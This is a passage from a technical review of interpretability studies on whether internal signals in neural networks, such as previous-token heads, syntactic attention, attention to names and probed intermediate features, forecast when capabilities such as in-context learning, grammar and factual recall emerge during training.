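If the previous-token score crosses its threshold at step 5,000, the rule forecasts the capability at about step 5,950. Howe's forecast range runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's step, or from step 5,550 to step 6,800. The observer would get about 950 steps of warning, and possibly as few as 550. If learning were slower and the precursor appeared at step 50,000, the same rule would give about 9,500 steps of warning.

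Howe found the proportion only after seeing the results, then tested it on five new runs at another learning rate. In all five, in-context learning arrived within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times as far into training as the precursor.

Some of this regularity is expected. A lower learning rate makes each update change the weights less, so both the precursor and the capability take longer to appear, and the ratio of the two times can stay about the same. The value of 0.84 also depends on the threshold set for the previous-token score. Howe has no explanation for this value and does not know whether it would hold for other capabilities or larger models. Public checkpoints are too far apart to test this.

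The equation based on batch and context size can forecast the arrival of in-context learning before training begins, but even in small models the forecast can be wrong by a third or more. Howe's rule is more precise, but it can't be used until training is about five sixths of the way to that point.

### A language in which the precursor misleads

The capability eventually appeared in all these runs. To find out how often the precursor appears without it, Howe also trained fifteen networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same artificial language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. The precursor appeared in none of the fifteen. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061.

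This result surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form anyway. They didn't form because they were no use for predicting this language. Each token depended only on the one immediately before it, which the network is already processing when it makes its prediction. Looking one position further back helps only if passages repeat.

Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depended on the current token and on one bit of information about the token before it. A previous-token head now lowered the loss by itself, whether or not the network could learn induction. In all 10 runs in which induction could not form, the precursor still appeared, between steps 650 and 4,400. For the run in which it appeared at step 4,400, the proportional rule would have wrongly forecast the capability at about step 5,200.

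A component can be necessary for a capability and form before it in every successful run, yet still be a poor sign that the capability is coming. The previous-token head formed because it was immediately useful, and the induction circuit used it later if induction helped predict the training data. Studying only successful runs would have hidden this.

Natural text probably resembles the second language more than the first. Names and stock phrases often span several tokens, so knowing the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing in the text repeats. Hoogland and colleagues' language model is consistent with this, since some of its heads began attending to the previous token while it was learning common short sequences. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads on natural text, so they would make a useful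 test, but the team did not measure previous-token attention in them.

Howe repaired the forecast by requiring two signals at the same evaluation: the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying. Each could be misleading alone, but together they gave no false alarms in either language. In ten successful runs in the second language, the combined signal put the networks in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. (The 80 runs behind the proportional rule include these ten, dated by the combined signal instead of the previous-token head alone.)

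The combined signal loses part of the precursor's advantage, because it cannot appear until copying has begun to improve, and by then a sensitive test of the model's outputs would also show a change. The internal measurement still helps an observer judge whether a small improvement in copying is the beginning of induction. But choosing the two signals required knowing how the circuit works, and setting the forecast range required earlier runs in which the capability had arrived. The false-alarm rate could be measured only because Howe had deliberately trained networks in which the capability could not form. Developers of the largest models usually train each one once, so they have no such set of runs.

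## Grammar and factual recall: attention patterns that form first

Howe changed the training language to test whether a precursor could appear without the capability that usually follows it. Two other teams changed attention patterns instead. One penalised a pattern that normally forms shortly before a language model improves at grammar. The other gave new networks the attention patterns of partly trained ones to see whether the new networks would learn facts sooner.

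### Reading grammar from attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. In training, it predicts 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage from the text on both sides.

In one common description of grammar, nearly every word in a sentence depends on another word, its parent. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in such links. One head may connect adjectives with their nouns, and another verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

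To measure it, they treated every head as a crude parser. The head's guess at the parent of word i is the word j with the largest value of

max(α_ij, α_ji)

where α_ij is the attention from word i to word j. For each type of grammatical link, they kept the head that guessed best. The share of words whose parent these heads identify correctly is the unlabeled attachment score. The team calculated it on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents with known grammatical structure.

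The score is task-specific, since someone has to choose to track grammar and supply annotated sentences. But unlike a linear probe, it has no weights to train, and it does not require a circuit found in the finished model, so an observer could compute it during a first training run.

Chen and colleagues measured the behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable, as with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The team hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT passes a pair if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

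Both curves bend sharply upwards during training. Chen and colleagues date each onset from the sharpest bend:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the attachment score or the BLiMP accuracy, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose Δ is 5,000 and the attachment score is 20 at step 15,000, 22 at step 20,000 and 50 at step 25,000. The gain after step 20,000 is 28 points and the gain before it is 2, so step 20,000 gets a value of 26. If no other step has a higher value, step 20,000 is the onset.

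This avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold for each score. However, the formula can't identify the bend as it happens, because it uses the score from Δ steps later and a comparison with the rest of the run.

### The loss falls as the structure forms

In all three of the team's ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off, while the bend in BLiMP accuracy came during the later part. If both onsets lie within the fall, the lead is at most about 10,000 steps, or a third of the training before the grammatical onset. Waiting 5,000 steps to confirm the first bend would use up at least half of that lead.

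Both bends remained when the team replaced the two accuracy scores with continuous measures (the attention weight on the correct word and the probability of the acceptable sentence relative to the other one), so thresholding does not explain them. The order of the two onsets has less support from other models. MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained from different random seeds, show similar rises, but both seem to occur within the first 20,000 steps, and the saved checkpoints are too far apart to date either rise precisely.

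The more serious problem for early warning is that the loss began to fall steeply as the structure formed, so someone who watched only the loss would have noticed a change at about the same time. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and most of those scores jumped at the structure onset too. BLiMP scores didn't show the change, but these other measures of the model's outputs did. The attachment score still helps indicate what the model is learning, since a falling loss could have many causes.

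One general-purpose measure may have changed slightly earlier. Chen and colleagues used the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many dimensions BERT's representations of its input occupied. This number dropped steeply just before the structure onset, then rose until the grammatical onset. But it also fell for most of the rest of training, so a drop alone would be an ambiguous signal.

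### Suppressing the structure during training

To test whether grammar depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_words + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

L_words is the usual loss on hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and for each pair γ adds the strongest attention weight that any head gives in each direction. A positive λ suppresses the structure by penalizing this attention, and a negative λ rewards the attention.

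| Training condition | Loss on hidden words, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

These are averages over three seeds, with standard errors of one to five percentage points on BLiMP.

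Neither onset was clearly visible under constant suppression. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar and that preventing it prevents the capability. The scores support the weaker conclusion that suppression removed the sudden rise and a good part of the ability, but not all of it. Chance is 50 per cent. At step 100,000 the suppressed models scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary models, and at step 300,000 their margin above chance was about half that of the ordinary models. Barez and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, which does not fit well either, because the suppressed models' average score fell between the two checkpoints.

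The penalty also suppresses more than the specialised attention pattern. A verb's subject determines whether the verb should be singular, and the subject is one of the verb's grammatical neighbours. Penalising attention between neighbours therefore obstructs information that the model needs. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause might be something closely associated with the structure. A penalty on grammatically unrelated pairs of words would help to separate these explanations.

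Their evidence about timing is harder to dismiss. When they changed the penalty to move the structure onset earlier or later, the grammatical onset still always came after it. When they promoted the structure, the grammatical onset came before the attachment score had stopped rising. They suggest that the structure only has to reach some level, without becoming stable, before the grammar improves.

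Promoting the structure, however, lowered the loss early in training but left the model much worse at predicting words later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly and slightly lowered the loss at step 100,000, but that advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. At about step 6,000, the suppressed models' loss began to fall faster as they learned another strategy, which seems to rely on distant words and make little use of grammar. Models released from the penalty well before this point recovered the structure. Models released long after it never showed the usual spike, and those released during the change did worst. A low attachment score early in training could therefore precede either a strong structure or none, depending on what else the model has learned.

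A higher attachment score also doesn't reliably indicate better grammar. Across 25 fully trained MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between attachment score and BLiMP accuracy. This doesn't rule out that grammatical ability depends on these attention patterns, because a requirement that every model meets can't explain why some models do better than others.

### Grammar circuits that change after the grammar is learned

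BERT fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, whereas most current language models predict the next token. Researchers who tracked grammar in next-token models have not found internal changes that precede grammatical ability by a comparable margin.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They chose five sets of BLiMP pairs for which they could observe when accuracy rose. In each set, they measured the attention from the word that differed between the two sentences to the earlier word that determined its correct form. This attention increased in a few heads around the time accuracy rose, and the difference in log-probability between the two sentences generally grew over the same interval. Unlike BERT's, these models' training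 loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when the grammar improved.

They did find an earlier change in the outputs. They split the pairs by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80 per cent on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones. Anyone with access to the training text could use this gap, without looking at the model's attention, as a warning that the model may soon apply a rule more widely.

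The meaning of an ambiguous word depends on a neighbouring word. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) identifies heads in small Pythia models whose attention to that neighbour similarly increases as the models get better at disambiguation.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found large internal changes after models had learned subject-verb agreement. They tested whether Pythia models prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model had to get both right to pass. At step 512 every model passed less than 2 per cent of the time, because they all preferred the singular. By step 2,000 the median pass rate among ten 410-million-parameter models was 96.9 per cent, and a one-billion-parameter model reached 99 per cent.

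The circuit kept changing after that point. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of individual heads, either with an average or with those from the other sentence in the pair, and measured how much the model's preference between verbs changed. In the billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 initially carried nearly all the information about number from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and remained so until the end of training, at step 143,000. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

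The circuits also tended to shrink. The team counted the neurons at the subject's position needed to account for half of the effect. In the billion-parameter model, this number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back up to 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose sharply when the training loss spiked. None of these changes brought a new grammatical capability.

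As with the induction heads that Xu tracked, the heads in the finished model don't reliably show which heads formed first. Tracing the leading head back through training would date the circuit to step 18,000, about 16,000 steps after the model had learned agreement. Someone observing the run could also mistake the new head for a sign that the model was about to learn something. The attachment score at least avoids the dating error, because it uses whichever heads work best at each checkpoint.

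### A plateau before factual recall

Facts provide a cleaner test than grammar because researchers can invent them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on biographies of fictional people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home city. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, in random order, and the wording varied between biographies.

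The network could not infer one fact from another, so it had to have stored where "James Frida Zhu" studied to predict it. Zucchet and colleagues tested the network on each person using sentence templates they had left out of that person's training biographies, so memorising a sentence was not enough.

The researchers compared the loss on the attributes with a baseline, the lowest loss a network could reach without learning anything about individuals. With 200 equally likely universities, for example, the baseline for the university is ln 200, or about 5.3. The average baseline over the six attributes is about 6.8. A network with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

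Training went through three phases. The network first learned which attribute values were possible, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there, with recall accuracy near zero. Finally, the network began to associate people with their attributes, and its loss fell further while recall accuracy rose.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. In the standard set-up, each training step used 128 biographies from a population of 64,000, so each person came up about once every 500 steps, or 32 times in a full run of 16,000 steps. With 128,000 people, each came up half as often. The same phases appeared under different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

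Zucchet and colleagues looked for the cause in the circuit that earlier researchers had found in larger language models. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token. The multilayer perceptrons then retrieve what the weights store about that person. When the network has to output an attribute, attention in the last layer takes the relevant information from the name.

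This last step also affects learning. When the network predicts the wrong university, the correction travels back through the same attention. The weights that store facts about the person receive most of the correction if the network attends mainly to the name, but little of it if attention is scattered over the rest of the text. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) isolates this difficulty in a regression task in which one token out of as many as 512 matters. With 512 tokens, evenly spread attention would give that token a weight of 1/512, and training begins with a plateau.

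In the biography networks, attention from the attribute to the name was low while the network was first learning general statistics, then rose throughout the plateau. The loss on the attributes stayed near the baseline as attention rose, even though loss is a continuous score. In that respect, the biography networks are a stronger case of hidden progress than BERT's grammar.

One part of the circuit, the attention that gathers the parts of a name, would not have been a useful warning. It appeared within a few hundred steps, perhaps because it also helped the network predict which sentence template would come next. Like Howe's previous-token heads in the second artificial language, it may have formed for an immediate benefit unrelated to the later capability.

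*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) follows GPT-2 Small, which had already learned ordinary language, as it continues training on new facts. As the circuits for recalling those facts form, the share of "mover heads" in them rises from almost nothing. These heads carry information about a fact's subject to the position where the model predicts the answer.

### Giving a new network an older network's attention

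Rising attention to names could be a side effect of learning. To test whether it was useful, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a reference network at several points in its training. They then trained a new network from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those of one saved copy. At every step, the copy processed the same biographies and determined how much weight each of the new network's heads gave to each token. The new network had to learn everything else, including what information the heads should carry.

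The new network generally learned faster with attention patterns from later copies, and most of the improvement came from copies saved during the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than an untrained network's, which fits the finding that early attention goes to words indicating the type of attribute instead of to names.

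The copies from within the plateau are the most informative. A copy from after the plateau had already learned some facts, and its attention patterns could reflect them. Copies from during the plateau had learned almost no facts, but their attention patterns still helped, so something in the network had improved while its recall scores had not.

The experiment replaced all the attention patterns at once, so it doesn't show which part of the circuit caused the effect. The evidence that attention from attributes to names was responsible comes from the separate measurements, which Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge are purely correlational.

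The patching result also helps explain why training on more people lengthens the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a network must train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that attributes belong to individuals. But the networks with ready-made attention had no plateau, even though they trained on each person's biographies no more often. Repetition therefore seems to matter mainly for learning where to attend, and less for storing each fact afterwards.

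### What shortens the plateau

If so, a network should get through the plateau faster when some people appear often in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^(−α), so that everyone is equally common at α = 0. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. Higher values of α made the plateau longer again, probably because the network overfitted to the most common people.

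After the plateau, unequal frequencies slow learning because the network takes longer to learn about rare people. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this by training first on a small group and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the best such schedule reached 95 per cent accuracy. A network trained on only 83,000 people for the whole run recalled 98 per cent of their attributes, which would be 63 per cent of the full population's. The gain from starting with a small group therefore did not come only from having fewer people to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* also reports that repetition helps, both within a sequence and across training examples.

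These results allow rough predictions of how the plateau will change with the data, but nobody has used the attention measurements to forecast when it will end. An observer could have made those measurements during a first run, since the idea of watching attention to names came from studies of other models. But the observer would not have known what threshold meant that recall was close.

The circuit also reveals little about which facts the network will learn. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a network on facts about one group of people after another, later groups became easier to learn, probably because the attention patterns had already improved. An observer might get one warning that the network is becoming able to recall facts, but no further warning before it learns each new set.

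The warning would have covered errors as well as accurate recall. Soon after the plateau, the networks also began to give confident wrong answers about people who had never appeared in training. Their loss on these people rose above the baseline, so they did worse than a network whose confidence reflected its lack of information.

### Blocking a structure and supplying one

Chen's intervention tests whether a network can do without a structure while it learns, which ablating heads in a finished BERT could not show. The suppressed BERT models lost much of their grammatical ability, so this ability depends at least partly on the structure or on something closely tied to it.

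The patching experiment tests whether a missing structure holds learning back. Better attention removed the plateau, so most of the delay comes from the time the network takes to develop it. This does not show that the circuit is necessary. Zucchet and colleagues think a network could still learn facts slowly without it, and the three phases also appeared when they replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which processes tokens one after another.

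Each study also provides some evidence of the other kind. Promoting grammatical attention in BERT sped up early learning but did harm later. A network trained on biographies learned more slowly when it had to use attention patterns from step 1,000 throughout training, which is a partial form of blocking.

For early warning, the copies saved during the plateau matter most, because they show that an internal change was useful before recall improved. The biography networks' attention patterns helped train another network at this stage, whereas in the sparse parity experiments, a checkpoint from a comparable stage had been of little help in teaching another network through its outputs. Using this as a test would take a lot of compute, since the observer has to train a second network to find out whether the first has made progress.

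## Intermediate results and concepts present before correct outputs

In the networks that learned biographies, attention to names improved while recall was still near zero. Attention determines where a network gets information, but not what it computes from that information. Several teams have therefore looked for intermediate results and concepts, such as the carry in a sum or the colour of an object, in networks whose outputs were still wrong. They used linear probes, ablations and interventions on activations, which do not all measure when the same event happens.

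### Ten problems with known intermediate steps

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained transformers on ten standard algorithmic problems, including adding and multiplying binary numbers, finding the shortest path through a graph, and finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. Textbook algorithms solve all ten, so the team knew which intermediate results to look for. No model made more than one pass through its training data, so the models did not first memorise examples the way grokking networks do.

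For each compute budget, the team tried many model sizes and settings and kept the model with the lowest loss. On six of the ten tasks, the loss fell in two phases, first slow and then fast, as the budget grew. On four of these, including addition, it stayed roughly constant and then dropped to almost nothing. On the other two, multiplication and breadth-first search (visiting the points of a graph in order of their distance from a start), it fell gradually and then steeply. Individual training runs showed similar phases. The largest-sum task had no separate phases with sequences of 8 numbers but developed them with longer sequences.

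### Reading the carry from a network that cannot add

In the addition task, the model reads two binary numbers, smallest bit first, and writes their sum one bit at a time. In this notation, 3 + 1 = 4 becomes 11 + 10 = 001. Each output bit is

z_i = x_i ⊕ y_i ⊕ c_i

where x_i and y_i are the input bits, c_i is the carry from the previous position, and the result is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. For the second bit of 3 + 1, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the carry is 1, so the output is 0.

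This is a parity, so partial progress doesn't show in the loss, as with sparse parity. A model that computes the carry correctly but cannot use one of the input bits has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that output bit, the same as guessing. Naidu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model with some of the subroutines right still makes errors while others are missing.

To look for the carry, the researchers ran 10,000 new sums through each model and trained a linear probe for each layer and output position to tell whether the carry was 0 or 1. They tested the best probe for each position on another 1,000 sums and compared it with probes of a model that had the same architecture but random weights. At early positions, the probes beat this baseline at compute budgets where the task loss was still flat.

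The team calls the carry a quiet feature because it becomes readable before the loss drops. They found other quiet features in multiplication, the largest-sum task and breadth-first search. Loud features, such as the best sum ending at each number, became readable only during or after the drop. Most of these comparisons are between separate models with different compute budgets, although quiet features also came first within single runs. The team did not define an onset for either curve, so the results show the order of the changes but not how many training steps separated them.

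Averaging may account for part of the probes' apparent lead over the task loss. The loss is averaged over all 17 output bits of a 16-bit sum, while the probes that succeeded first covered only early positions. Learning only the second and third output bits would lower the average loss by about 12 per cent, which is easy to overlook beside a later fall to almost zero. Comparing each probe with the loss on the same output bit would be a fairer test.

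The probe may also be doing some of the calculation. The carry is the majority of the two previous input bits and the flipped previous output bit. In 3 + 1, the first two input bits are both 1 and the first output bit is 0, which flips to 1, so the carry is 1. A linear classifier can compute a majority, so if a model had only copied those three bits to the right position, a probe could still recover a carry that the model had not computed. The random-weights baseline does not rule this out, because an untrained model has not learned which bits to copy.

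### Removing the carry

To test whether the models used these features, Naidu and colleagues moved the activations to the nearest point at which the probe could not decide:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

Here x is the vector of activations, and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. The change removes the information the probe uses and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. As a control, the team removed random directions instead, 32 times for each feature.

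| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
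| Breadth-first search | Points still to be visited | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Removing the carry direction found by the probe raised the 16-bit addition model's loss by a factor of about 40 million, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. The trained model therefore used something along the probe's direction. But the loss after the removal was only 0.031, which means the model still typically gave the right token a probability of about 97 per cent. With no information about the carry, its loss would have been close to 0.69, so most of that information must have survived elsewhere in the network.

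Some ablations did not affect performance. In 16-bit addition, a probe could read the next bit of the first number, but the model added just as well without that feature. In 32-bit addition, the same ablation made the model worse than guessing. A successful probe therefore does not show whether ablating the feature will hurt performance.

The losses in the table also show that these models had already learned their tasks, so the ablations do not show whether a model used the feature during the plateau. Removing the carry during the plateau would not show this either, because the loss then is already about what it would be without the carry.

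*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) follows a network that learns to predict line breaks by representing the number of characters. Removing that representation had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the representation took shape. Repeated ablation can therefore show when a network begins to rely on a feature, which will usually be when its outputs improve.

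A model's reliance on intermediate results can also weaken. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked models that reason in their hidden states instead of in written steps, and found that accuracy can rise while a model responds less to edits that change the correct answer. Naidu and colleagues found that, at the largest compute budgets, many of the quiet features also faded after the loss had dropped. They suggest that the models had switched to other representations, but did not investigate this. A progress measure built from the best-trained model, like the one Nanda and colleagues built for modular addition, could miss a feature that had disappeared by then.

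The order in which features appeared was not reliable enough to show how far a model is from gaining a capability, because some pairs of results appeared at about the same time even though one depends on the other.

### Changing attention during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested dependence by intervening during training. Their one-layer transformer read 16 numbers and had to output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Each output depends on only one or two inputs, so they could measure the share of attention that went to those inputs.

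Between about steps 50 and 150, this share rose while the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention on the right inputs by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made it learn much later. When Gopalani and Hu started training with attention weights that were already trained, the plateau disappeared. Starting with an already trained multilayer perceptron or embeddings did not help.

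The evidence that learning depends on attention is therefore stronger here than in the tests on finished models. However, the network's outputs were also changing during the plateau. It learned early on to copy the first number. It also tended to repeat itself. After about 50 steps, about 80 per cent of its output tokens matched the next one, and this share fell as attention improved. Someone who counted repetitions would have had some warning without examining the network's internals. Gopalani and Hu also found this repetition early in the training of Pythia and OLMo.

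### An intermediate answer that is readable but not yet useful

Probes can succeed long before a model gains the ability researchers are interested in. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented facts and on two-hop questions, which combine two facts. In the two-hop question "Where was the author of this book born?", the author is the bridge entity. To see whether the model represented the bridge entity, they converted a hidden state directly into a prediction over the model's vocabulary.

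The right entity could be recovered from the hidden state 92 per cent of the time when the model had only memorised its training data and could not answer new two-hop questions, and 99 per cent of the time once it could answer them. The early score was high because the training data also included single facts, so the model already had to produce the author's name after "the author of this book". In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at that point is the same whether or not a second relation follows, so the representation formed for single facts also appeared in two-hop questions.

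A stricter test was to move the hidden state from one question into another and check whether the answer changed to the one that followed from the transplanted entity. It almost never did before the model could answer new two-hop questions. The test gives no early sign of that ability because it succeeds only if the model has both a usable bridge entity and a working second step, and a failure does not show which is missing.

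With larger models or three-hop questions, hidden states for the same bridge entity became similar early, and accuracy on new questions rose gradually afterwards. Ye and colleagues conclude that this similarity is probably necessary for the ability but not sufficient.

Models can also reason without intermediate answers that can be read this way. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied a model that learned to follow chains of ten relations. Lam-Muir could not recover the intermediate entities through the model's output vocabulary at any checkpoint.

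In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to complete sentences from an artificial grammar for which the expected loss at each stage of learning can be calculated. Probes matched each stage to a hidden grammatical variable. But Parley probed only one checkpoint per stage, which is too few to tell whether the variable appeared before the loss fell or at the same time.

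### A content signal at 2.5 per cent accuracy

In a later paper, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) looked for early signs of multi-hop reasoning in the same kind of model. The model has 30 million parameters and a recurrent-depth design, which applies the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. One score was meant to show whether the model's internal activity depended on the content of a question. Because parsing the question is enough to produce a high score, Lam-Muir measured a control for parsing and set a threshold in advance that the signal had to exceed.

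At one training checkpoint, the score was 93.25, compared with 88.5 for the control and 89.5 for the boundary. Accuracy on new two-hop questions was 2.5%.

Lam-Muir concludes only that, at that point, the content signal exceeded both references while accuracy was near the floor. Lam-Muir calls this a local observation about order and does not use it to date any mechanism. This caution is justified because the signal cleared the boundary by only 3.75, the control scored nearly as high, and the measurement does not show that the model used the content.

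Lam-Muir also trained probes to pick the final answer from forty possibilities, using only questions that the model could not yet answer.

| Wording of the questions | Probe accuracy | Untrained model | Baseline from answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-like sentences | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Opaque symbols | 10.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Both results were statistically significant but weak. In the English-like version, the correct predictions came from only 16 of the 40 answers. Some information about the answer was present before the model could give it, but far less than a complete answer.

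Lam-Muir found that plotting probe accuracy across training would have been meaningless, because a question leaves the sample as soon as the model answers it correctly. Suppose the sample has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a probe can read the answer to 20 per cent of the easy ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 12 per cent. When the model learns to answer the easy questions, they drop out and probe accuracy falls to 4 per cent, although no information has disappeared.

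A fixed set of questions would avoid this bias. Lam-Muir needed a set with at least two questions for each of the forty answers, all still unanswered at two consecutive checkpoints. None of the 136 pairs of checkpoints had such a set, so Lam-Muir did not collect the data. The same bias could affect any study that probes only the examples a model gets wrong.

With English-like sentences, the model took 13,055 epochs to learn three-hop questions and then only 8 to learn four-hop ones. Lam-Muir leaves open whether the four-hop ability had been developing unseen during the earlier epochs. Accuracy on four-hop questions never rose above 3 in 40 in that period, which neither supports nor excludes this possibility.

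### Drawing a small blue circle

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tried to elicit an ability directly instead of looking for signs of it. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles from a description of colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination the models had never seen.

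The team tracked each model's progress in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. A separate classifier scored the colour and size of the generated images, and the two scores gave the model's position. If red and large are 0 and blue and small are 1, a small blue circle is at (1, 1). When asked for one, models at first drew something closer to a circle from the training set, so their path led towards a large blue or a small red circle. The path later turned sharply towards (1, 1). Models learned a concept sooner when its two values looked more different, for example when the red and blue were further apart.

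Park and colleagues then took checkpoints from five runs and asked for a small blue circle in three ways. The ordinary prompt specified the usual shade of blue. "Overprompting" specified a stronger blue, going from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue to as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The third method left the prompt alone and changed the vector h into which the model had converted it:

h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

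The vectors h_blue and h_large are the components of h along the directions for blue and large. The coefficients α and β set how strongly to add one and subtract the other.

With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded. The two other methods worked in every run from about step 6,000, which was about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts did in the runs where they worked at all.

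Park and colleagues infer two phases of learning, in which the model first becomes able to vary colour and size independently and then learns to connect ordinary descriptions to that ability. To test this, they replaced the part of earlier checkpoints that processes the description with the same part from the final checkpoint. In some runs, the earlier checkpoints could then draw small blue circles from about the time the other methods began to work, but in other runs they could not, so the support for a separate second phase is partial.

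The gap was wider in harder settings. One version with coloured shapes hid the colour word in half the prompts for one training class. Overprompting worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. On photographs of faces, ordinary prompts never in 2 million steps produced women with hats, a combination missing from training. Changing the internal vector began to produce them around step 500,000.

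### Whether the gap is a lead or a weak test

If a capability is whatever a stated test of outputs can detect, overprompting is a better test. It requires no access to the model's internals, and it worked as early as the internal intervention did. By that test, the models could draw small blue circles at step 6,000. The 2,000 steps separate the first successes on two tests of outputs, so they don't measure how long an internal change preceded the capability.

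Images generated from ordinary prompts also showed a sign of the change. The team used these images to calculate the model's path through concept space, which turned sharply at about the same step at which the other methods began to work. Accuracy did not reflect the turn because an image counted as correct only when both colour and size were right. Scoring the two concepts separately would have revealed the same sign without an intervention.

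The interventions still provide information that the scores do not, because they show that the model could already produce the combination. Park and colleagues tried up to 16 pairs of values for α and β, but this search is unlikely to have forced out a blue circle regardless of what the model had learned, because none of the methods worked before about step 6,000. The ability also appeared abruptly under the better methods. The team found no gradual internal build-up before it, whereas the rotation circuit in modular addition did build up gradually.

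An intervention can also create the ability it seems to reveal. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first Pythia checkpoint that could complete a given prompt, such as a repeated series of numbers, and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the checkpoint just before it. This made the earlier checkpoint much more likely to give the right answer.

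This is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked. It does not show that the model had a hidden ability, because the missing part came from the later checkpoint. The attention patterns and the ability normally appeared between the same two checkpoints, so the patterns did not measurably precede the ability. The test also requires a later checkpoint, so nobody could have run it when training had only reached the earlier one. Park's transplant from the final checkpoint has the same limitation, but overprompting and the change to h use only the checkpoint being tested.

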